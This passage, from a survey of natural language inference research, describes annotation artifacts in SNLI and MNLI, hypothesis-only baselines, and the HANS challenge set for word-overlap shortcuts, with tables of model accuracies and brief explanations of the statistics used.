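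| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Negated the scene or swapped part of it | "Three dogs racing on racetrack." | "Three cats race on a track." |

A worker in a hurry can use "sleeping" to contradict almost any activity. "Cat" is probably common in contradictions because many of the photographs show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) later counted two-word phrases and found similar patterns. Every SNLI hypothesis with "nobody is" is a contradiction, "a human" and "is outside" point to entailment, and phrases about intentions, such as "going to" and "waiting for", point to neutral.

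The instructions to SNLI's workers may have encouraged some of this. Their example of an entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors", two of the most predictive words for that label, and their neutral example added a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think these examples primed the workers. Something similar seems to happen when language models write the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that "There" at the start of a sentence predicts entailment in such data but not in SNLI, possibly because the models copied it from examples in their prompts.

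The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers apparently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that the premise also contains, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length predicts the label less well in MNLI.

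The classifier reaches 67% accuracy by combining many small clues. No single word contributes much, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare.

### The same check on other datasets

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The gain was 35 percentage points on SNLI, where the network scored 69.0%, and about 20 points on each of MNLI's two development sets. SNLI and MNLI were the only two datasets in which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. Among the other eight, the gain on the test set exceeded seven points for only one dataset.

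A dataset called SPR shows that a model given only the hypothesis can succeed without artifacts. SPR's hypotheses state properties of things mentioned in the premise, for example that some experts, or a campaign, were sentient. Anyone can guess that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. The model scored 86.6% without the premises, while the best published result with them was 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such background knowledge from statistical accidents, but it still means that many of the pairs do not test inference.

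In another dataset, FN+, bad grammar was a clue to the label. A program had created the hypotheses by replacing words, often clumsily. Poliak and colleagues read 100 hypotheses that the network had labelled correctly, 50 entailed and 50 not entailed. They found 88% of the entailed hypotheses grammatical, but only 20% of the others.

Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI with SICK is better evidence that the writing procedure makes the label predictable from the hypothesis. Both corpora describe everyday scenes and draw on the same photo captions, but SICK's sentences come from altering existing captions with hand-written rules. Tsuchiya trained a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the probabilities of the individual words under each label. It scored 63.3% on SNLI hypotheses, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On SICK it scored 56.7%, the same as always answering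 "neutral". SICK also has far fewer training pairs, so the classifier may have missed weaker clues.

### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues also used a hypothesis-only model, fastText, to split test sets into pairs it labelled correctly, which they called *easy*, and pairs it did not, which they called *hard*. They then trained three of the best models of the time on complete pairs and scored them separately on each subset.

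| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI matched easy | MNLI matched hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

ESIM scored 85.8% overall on SNLI in this experiment, but the easy pairs, about two thirds of the test set, hid much weaker performance on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts and are worse at recognising entailment than researchers had thought.

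The gap probably overstates reliance on artifacts somewhat. In a small share of SNLI's test pairs, the majority vote overruled the writer's label. The hypothesis in such a pair still has wording typical of the writer's label, so fastText tends to predict that label, which counts as an error and puts the pair in the hard subset. Many of these pairs are also disputable, so even a model that ignored artifacts would do worse on them.

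Tsuchiya made a similar split with the naive Bayes classifier. Two LSTMs, an older type of network, scored 87.8% and 90.1% on the easy pairs and 57.8% and 65.6% on the hard ones. As a more direct check, Tsuchiya then replaced every word in the premises with a symbol for an unknown word, without retraining the networks. They still labelled 66.0% and 56.7% of the easy pairs correctly, though always giving the most common label would have scored only about 37%. On the hard pairs they fell to about 34%. The networks had therefore learned a way to guess from the hypothesis. However, Elazar and colleagues point out that a model's answers to such unnatural inputs may not reflect how it treats ordinary pairs.

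Deleting the easy pairs from the training data can create new clues to the label. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes all the contradictions containing "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and so become a clue to those labels. Deletion would also discard pairs that are mostly labelled correctly and contain facts worth learning, such as that a dog is an animal.

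### A significance test for single words

PMI depends on the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, and rare words need special treatment such as the added counts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a significance test that takes a word's frequency into account directly. It starts from the assumption that the word is unrelated to the label, so that with three balanced labels each has a probability of *p*₀ = 1/3 when the word is present. If the word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences have a given label, the test computes

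*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

The denominator is the standard deviation that *p̂* would have by chance. Suppose 900 hypotheses contain a word and 450 of them are contradictions. Then *p̂* is 0.500, the denominator is √(0.222/900) = 0.0157, and *z* is 0.167/0.0157, so the share of contradictions is about 10.6 standard deviations above one third.

SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so testing each at the usual 1% significance level would flag hundreds of them by chance. Gardner and colleagues divided that level by the number of words (the Bonferroni correction), so a word needs a *z* of about 5 to be flagged. The share of a word's examples that must have the same label to reach this *z* depends on how common the word is.

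| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 90 | 58% |
| 900 | 41% |
| 9,000 | 36% |
| 90,000 | 34% |

The test flagged many more words in SNLI than PMI had, including very common ones that are only weakly associated with a label. "For" and "to" had the highest *z* for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. A high *z* is strong evidence that a word is associated with a label, but the association can be weak.

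Gardner and colleagues also offer a simple model of how such links arise, for a task with two labels. Imagine a writer who thinks of examples in which a certain word is equally common under both labels. Whenever the word turns up with the second label, the writer discards the example with probability *r* and thinks of another. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the first label is

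1 / (2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0 the share is one half, and with *r* = 0.5 it is two thirds. Collecting more examples from the same writers makes the bias easier to detect and easier for a model to learn, but does not bring the share back to one half.

To test whether models learn these weaker links, Gardner and colleagues used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the model each word on its own. The model's probability for entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher with the high-*z* words than with the low-*z* words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a RoBERTa model trained on the far smaller RTE data, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a single word is a very unnatural input and that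 a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

### Whether every such correlation is spurious

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should by itself help predict the label, because meaning comes from how words combine. They call such tasks *competency problems* and regard every correlation in them between a single word and a label as spurious, even one that looks reasonable. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

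Most NLI researchers already shared the intuition that no word in the hypothesis should determine the label. The hypothesis about swimming children in Tsuchiya's example can have any of the three labels, depending on the premise.

Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the claim treats very different kinds of correlation as the same. Suppose that the people writing restaurant reviews like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the sentence positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative, so the label depends on the adjective and not on the noun. Other reviewers might well dislike pizza but are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult, so a model that relies on "pizza" is much more likely to fail on new data.

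Eisenstein adds that a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. If reviewers negated exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones, "delicious" would be as common in complaints ("wasn't delicious") as in praise. It would pass Gardner and colleagues' test, although replacing it with "disappointing" would still reverse the meaning. Such balance almost never occurs, so nearly every word in a real dataset will be correlated with some label. Eisenstein concludes that researchers need to understand the task to decide which correlations are dangerous. The statistical test can still identify words to check, since a word that is spurious in this causal sense will also be correlated with the label.

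The distinction is difficult to apply to NLI, as contradictions about cats show. If a premise describes three dogs racing, changing "cats" to "dogs" in the hypothesis turns a contradiction into an entailment, so the label depends on the word. Yet "cat" predicts contradiction across SNLI only because of which photographs the captions describe. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats such words as a separate kind of spurious feature, one that the label depends on, and argues that this kind is the more common one in language tasks. A good model has to use the word "cat" together with the premise.

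### Clues that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only model can miss artifacts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this with two artificial versions of SNLI. In one, they copied each pair three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with that label's name. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it can do no better than chance, while a model that also gets the premise can score 100% without any inference.

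A premise-only model would expose that trick, so the other version hides the label in a pair of code words, with A, C or E in the premise and B, D or F in the hypothesis.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

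Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence gives anything away by itself. Together they determine the label completely.

Feng and colleagues then looked for the same kind of clue in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise, so with one extra word it solved about 15% of the pairs that had counted as hard. For example, given "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the model correctly answered contradiction. Several training premises describe children smiling at a camera, although nothing about a camera rules out crying.

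A low hypothesis-only score is limited evidence that a dataset is free of artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 21% to 29% without the premise and cites them as a sign that the data are free of simple artifacts. But a model that answered "neutral" whenever it lacked a premise could also score this low, even if the hypotheses contained clues. The test also can't detect clues that appear only when a model sees both sentences.

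In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) looked for clues across the premise and hypothesis by deleting whole word classes from MNLI. Without its nouns, the hypothesis "The third plant was a different type from the first two" becomes "The third was a different from the first two". They fine-tuned BERT-base and tested it on the matched development set, removing words from the training data, the test data or both.

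| Words removed | From training data | From test data | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Conjunctions | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.1% |
| Verbs | 81.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| Adverbs | 80.2% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Nouns | 80.7% | 69.8% | 73.4% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 71.1% | 52.9% | 61.3% |

Talman and colleagues argue that many of the damaged pairs make no sense, so a model that still labels nearly three quarters of them correctly must be using artifacts. Damaging the pairs lowered accuracy much more on ANLI, a later corpus whose writers tried to fool a model. Removing the nouns from the first of its three test sets cut RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7%.

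The MNLI results are suggestive, but some damaged pairs still support a real inference. For example, BERT correctly labelled as a contradiction a pair whose premise had become "To be sure, not all are" and whose hypothesis had become "Every single is a". A reader can see that "not all" conflicts with "every single" without knowing what the sentences are about. Talman and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the damaged pairs, so the experiment cannot separate this kind of reasoning from the use of artifacts. The results from damaging only the training data are also hard to interpret, because BERT had already learned a great deal about nouns in pretraining.

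Removing adverbs from the test data hurt performance almost as much as removing nouns, even though the training data contain about four and a half times as many nouns as adverbs. This may be because taggers usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs, and these words affect the meaning of a sentence and are also among the clues to contradiction.

### Whether models that read both sentences use the clues

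A high hypothesis-only score proves that the hypotheses contain clues to the label, but not that a model trained on complete pairs depends on them, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also notes. The hypothesis-only model could only use those clues, whereas a model given the premise as well might learn the intended task.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They used RoBERTa-base, which scored 91% on SNLI with the premise and 70% without it. They chose 300 test pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words of both sentences, ignoring their order. They then rewrote each premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. In one pair, the original premise describes a little girl walking an ox through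 a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

| Original label | Label after the edit | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
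| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

A model that used only the hypothesis would have repeated its old answers and got almost all of these pairs wrong. RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it mostly relied on the premise. But that is 18 points below its ordinary score, and it failed on more than half of the pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. Hypotheses written to be neutral often contain an added detail or purpose, which may have biased the model towards its old answer. However, each row covers only 50 pairs, and people also find it difficult to tell neutral from entailment.

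Elazar and colleagues automated the idea to apply it to many models and datasets. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The new premise is normally unrelated to the hypothesis, so the answer should change to neutral. Models trained on the small RTE dataset, which has only two labels, changed their answers at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MNLI did so between 47% and 82% of the time, with RoBERTa-large at 70%.

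Reliance on clues also varied between tasks. On MNLI, the clues were strong and models often ignored the change of premise. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model given only part of the input could score 98.5%, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers about 98% of the time or more when the other part changed. The strength of a dataset's clues therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a model trained on the full input uses them.

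A model's answer on MNLI can also stay the same because of the same-event assumption rather than reliance on the hypothesis. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out for a related reason. When they checked 50 randomly matched captions by hand, only 70% were neutral, because so many captions mention a man, a woman or a boy who could be the same person. The method can also overstate how much a model relies on the premise. A random premise usually shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that judged pairs only by word overlap would change its answer and appear to have read the premise.

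## HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

A model can use the premise without doing inference if it only checks whether the two sentences share words. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, tested for this with sentence pairs in which both sentences contain exactly the same words. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman". InferSent, a network trained on SNLI that scored 84.8% on the SNLI test set, labelled almost all of these pairs as entailment, although half were contradictions.

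SNLI's training data encourage this mistake. Contradictions make up a third of all pairs, but only 25% of the 10,000 pairs with the most word overlap and 8.5% of the top 1,000. Heavy overlap is stronger evidence against contradiction than for entailment, since 41% of the top 1,000 pairs are neutral. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers reused the premise's words in entailed hypotheses to save effort.

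In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied the word-overlap shortcut in models trained on MNLI. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a *challenge set*, which is a test set designed to expose suspected weaknesses.

### Three nested shortcuts

HANS tests for three shortcuts. In the table, an arrow leads from each premise to its hypothesis, and the shortcut predicts entailment every time.

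| Shortcut | The premise is assumed to entail | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made from its words | "The judge was paid by the actor" → "The actor paid the judge" | "The actor was paid by the judge" → "The actor paid the judge" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
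| Constituent | Any complete unit of its grammar | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

A constituent is a group of words that forms a complete grammatical unit, such as the clause "the actor slept". Every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and every such run is made of words from the premise. The cases therefore nest:

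constituent ⊂ subsequence ⊂ lexical overlap.

In the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but do not form a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and it was the senator who danced. The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" omits "was" and "by" from its premise, "The actor was paid by the judge", so only the overlap shortcut applies. A model that uses the overlap shortcut will fail on all three kinds of pair, so errors on constituent pairs do not prove that the model recognises constituents.

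### Evidence for the shortcuts in MNLI's training pairs

McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training set for pairs to which each shortcut applies. Each row's counts include those in the rows below it.

| Shortcut | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

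A model that gave entailment a probability of 0.89 on each of the 2,419 overlap pairs, and split the rest equally between the other two labels, would have an average loss of 0.42 on them. A model that gave all three labels equal probability would have a loss of 1.10.

Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap shortcut and add a second one, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise is negated. The other 128 exceptions are about one in 3,000 of the 392,702 training pairs. One of them has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

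These 128 pairs are also hard to distinguish from labelling errors. They make up 5.6% of the overlap pairs after excluding the 133 negated ones, which is less than the 7% or more of MNLI's training labels that probably lack majority support.

Counts of the exceptions vary. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 pairs in MNLI that are not entailments although every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The counts probably differ because the two groups matched words differently. By either count, the exceptions are less than 0.2% of the training data.

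The ordinary test sets can hardly show whether a model relies on the overlap shortcut. If exceptions are as common in the test data as McCoy and colleagues found in the training data, about seven of the 10,000 matched pairs contradict the shortcut. A model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

In an earlier pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) found signs that models combine the two shortcuts. They tested five LSTM networks on pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". The networks labelled between 3% and 24% of the pairs correctly. Most of the correct answers were on pairs with an irrelevant negation in the premise, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and "They heard the tapes". When McCoy and Linzen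 removed the negation words, accuracy fell to 3% or less.

### How HANS was built

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each shortcut, five in which its prediction is right and five in which it is wrong. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

One template for the subsequence shortcut combines the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

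The design includes three controls:

- **Plausibility.** The vocabulary consists mainly of nouns and verbs that combine sensibly in any role. HANS has no pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could reject because books do not read.
- **Familiar uses of verbs.** To label "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" correctly, a model needs to know that a whole clause can follow "believed". McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each grammatical pattern that the template requires.
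- **Separate categories.** Lexical-overlap pairs exclude subsequences and constituents, and subsequence pairs exclude constituents.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart in its sentence pairs. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the hypothesis may or may not be true, which suggests neutral. But a reader could also take the premise to imply that the actor did not help the judge, and MNLI's crowdworkers might have labelled the pair a contradiction.

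Models trained on MNLI produce separate probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest probability and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Another method is to add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction before comparing them with entailment. With probabilities of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction, the first method gives entailment and the second gives non-entailment. The two methods agree whenever one label has more than half the probability, which was almost always the case.

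### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues trained four models, DAM, ESIM, SPINN and BERT-base, on MNLI. DAM compares the words of the two sentences but ignores word order. ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
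|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models were nearly perfect where the shortcuts give the right answer, and mostly scored below 10% where the shortcuts give the wrong one. BERT averaged about 55% over the six parts of HANS, but it answered "entailment" to almost everything rather than guessing.

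The sum of a model's two accuracies for a shortcut shows how well it separates entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. A model that cannot separate them answers "entailment" to the same share *q* of each, so it scores *q* on the entailed pairs and 1 − *q* on the others, for a total of 100%. A perfect model's total is 200%. BERT's totals are 111% for overlap, 103% for subsequences and 114% for constituents, so it made only slight use of the grammar that distinguishes the two kinds of pair. The other models' totals are between 98% and 104%.

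BERT's accuracy varied a great deal between the 15 templates where the shortcuts fail.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis, not entailed | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| Overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
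| Overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
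| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
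| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |

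The first row shows the clearest failure, because the hypothesis swaps the subject and object. On passives, BERT predicted entailment regardless of who had helped whom, so it got every valid inference right and every invalid one wrong.

Researchers still get similar results from BERT-base. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 84.6% on MNLI after ordinary fine-tuning but 9.5% on the overlap pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that accuracy on such pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across training runs.

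Longer training can make the shortcut look weaker than it is. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base for one pass through MNLI and for six. With the longer training, accuracy rose from 3.6% to 43.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs but fell from 97.3% to 62.0% on the entailed ones. The sum of the two accuracies rose only from 101% to 106%, so the main change was that the model answered "entailment" less often. For BERT-large, the sum rose much more, from 119% to 151%.

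*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warns against treating BERT's failures as limits of newer systems. Of ten randomly sampled analyses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference, five covered only BERT, and none covered a model released after summer 2019. The warning applies to HANS, since Bandel and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large reached a median of 96% on the HANS overlap pairs.

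### Training data or model design

A model could score poorly on HANS because it cannot represent the relevant grammar, or because MNLI did not teach it to use that grammar for inference. McCoy and colleagues think MNLI is largely responsible. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require some ability to tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on HANS examples that swapped the two. SPINN's slightly better results on subsequences and constituents suggest that MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts, and that a model given a grammatical analysis can make more use of that evidence.

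*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) offers a way to separate the two explanations. Researchers train a model a little further on examples from the challenge set. If it then does well on both the challenge set and the original test, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails on the challenge set, the problem probably lies in the model itself. BERT scored close to 100% on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added pairs from the same templates to its training data, which suggests the problem was a gap in MNLI's training data.

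In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested whether the preference for entailment was already present after pretraining. They turned each pair into a sentence with a hidden word and had BERT choose between "yes", "maybe" and "no". Without fine-tuning, BERT correctly labelled 57.5% of HANS's entailed pairs and 53.1% of the others. After fine-tuning on at most a few hundred labelled pairs, the figures were 99.9% and 0.1%. Fine-tuning therefore created the preference, but it did not destroy an existing skill, since the pretrained model could barely tell the two kinds of pair apart.

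If MNLI is at fault, HANS may test something that models could not have learned from MNLI's training data. Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test of generalisation is fair only if the training data support the generalisation. The control on verbs partly meets this condition by ensuring that a model has seen each verb in the right patterns, but it does not ensure that MNLI shows what those patterns imply. HANS is therefore better evidence about what models learn from MNLI than about what they could learn from other data.

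### Objections to the test

Treating both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment makes non-entailed pairs easier for a three-label model to get right by chance, because two of its three possible answers count as correct. A model that guessed evenly among the three labels would score 67% on these pairs, far more than any of the four models scored. McCoy and colleagues also merged the labels in MNLI before training BERT, so that training and scoring used the same two labels. BERT then scored 4%, 2% and 20% on the three kinds of non-entailed pair.

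**Some of the sentences are hard for people.** McCoy and colleagues gave HANS sentence pairs to 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, along with ten very easy pairs as a check. They excluded the 105 who got any of the easy pairs wrong. The remaining 95 averaged 76% on HANS, while three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues compare the 76% with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman measured on MNLI. The real difference in difficulty is probably smaller, because the 92% comes from a majority vote of five people. Some HANS sentences, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", mislead readers at first. Most writers would put a comma after "presented". In an older psychology experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

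The workers were about equally accurate on the entailed pairs (75%) and the others (77%), while BERT labelled about 97% of the entailed pairs and 12% of the others correctly. If the workers had relied on word overlap, they would have done much better on the entailed pairs. Misleading grammar also cannot explain BERT's failure on a sentence as simple as "The senators mentioned the artist".

A few labels depend on how strictly one defines entailment. "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not make "The artists saw the authors" definitely true, so non-entailment is correct by MNLI's instructions. Under the older RTE definition, which requires the hypothesis to be most likely true, the same pair could count as entailment.

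The sentences in HANS, which describe people such as senators, bankers and doctors seeing and advising one another, are artificial and unlike most real text. McCoy and Linzen's pilot study partly addresses this objection, because they assembled its sentences from pieces of MNLI. They kept only the 88 of 200 pairs that at least two of three workers found sensible and judged not to be entailments.

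In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested sensitivity to word order on MNLI's own sentences. They scrambled each pair in 100 ways and found that RoBERTa gave the gold label to at least one scrambled version of 98.7% of the pairs. This is weak evidence by itself, because random guessing would also almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

Rajaee and colleagues ran a better test on human-written text. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and sorted SNLI's pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise.

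| Share of words in common | BERT on entailed pairs | BERT on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The first row closely resembles BERT's results on HANS, so the failure is not limited to sentences generated from templates. Rajaee and colleagues note that SNLI has labelling errors, especially among unusual pairs like these, so the 13.3% may be somewhat too low.

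The extreme preference for entailment nearly disappears once a single word of the hypothesis is missing from the premise. That word often decides the label, as when "Two men in wheelchairs" becomes "Two women in wheelchairs", and BERT can usually detect such a change. When overlap is low, BERT misses many valid entailments, such as "People are outside" from "A couple sits in the grass". HANS cannot reveal this error because every word of its hypotheses also appears in the premise.

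## RoBERTa and XLNet on other inference tests

HANS uses artificial sentences to expose one family of shortcuts. Training a model on one corpus and testing it on another can also show how general its skill is, without a specially designed test. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with six models and three corpora: SNLI, MNLI and SICK. SICK's sentences come from altering photo captions by rule.

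### Training on one corpus and testing on another

The table gives the results for ESIM and for BERT-base, the most accurate of the six.

| Model | Trained on | SNLI | MNLI matched | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | 88.0% | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| ESIM | MNLI | 66.4% | 76.8% | 47.9% |
| ESIM | Both | 87.5% | – | 54.5% |
| BERT-base | SNLI | 90.4% | 75.5% | 56.9% |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 80.4% | 84.0% | 55.0% |
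| BERT-base | Both | 90.6% | – | 59.1% |

BERT trained on SNLI scored 14.9 points lower on MNLI than on SNLI, while BERT trained on MNLI scored only 3.6 points lower on SNLI than on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that training on several genres helps. But part of the difference arises because MNLI is harder than SNLI, even for a model trained on MNLI. If we compare each model with a version trained on the corpus it is tested on, BERT loses 8.5 points on MNLI and 10.0 on SNLI, and ESIM loses 17.6 and 21.6. By that measure, MNLI's variety of genres gave neither model an advantage.

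SNLI and MNLI share their label definitions and nearly all of their procedure, so the accuracy lost in transfer between them probably comes from genre and from shortcuts that work in only one of the two. For example, hypothesis length predicts the label better in SNLI than in MNLI. The experiment can't separate the effect of genre from that of these shortcuts. Other shortcuts, such as predicting contradiction from "nobody" or "never", work in both corpora and help a model transfer without any inference.

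SICK is a better test of whether genre explains the drop in accuracy outside SNLI, because both datasets describe everyday scenes from photographs. All six models trained on SNLI scored between 53% and 57% on SICK, where always answering "neutral" would score about 57%. Genre can therefore explain little of this drop. A lack of word knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since KIM, a version of ESIM that also receives information about related words from the lexical database WordNet, scored 55.8%.

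### What SICK counts as a contradiction

SNLI and MNLI assume that both sentences describe the same event, but SICK's labels don't follow this rule consistently. *NeuralLog* (2021) points to two pairs with the same structure. SICK labels "A man is folding a tortilla" and "A man is unfolding a tortilla" as neutral, but "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar" as a contradiction. Both pairs are contradictions if each is about one man, and neutral if the men may be different. Bowman and colleagues illustrated this ambiguity with the boats sinking in two oceans.

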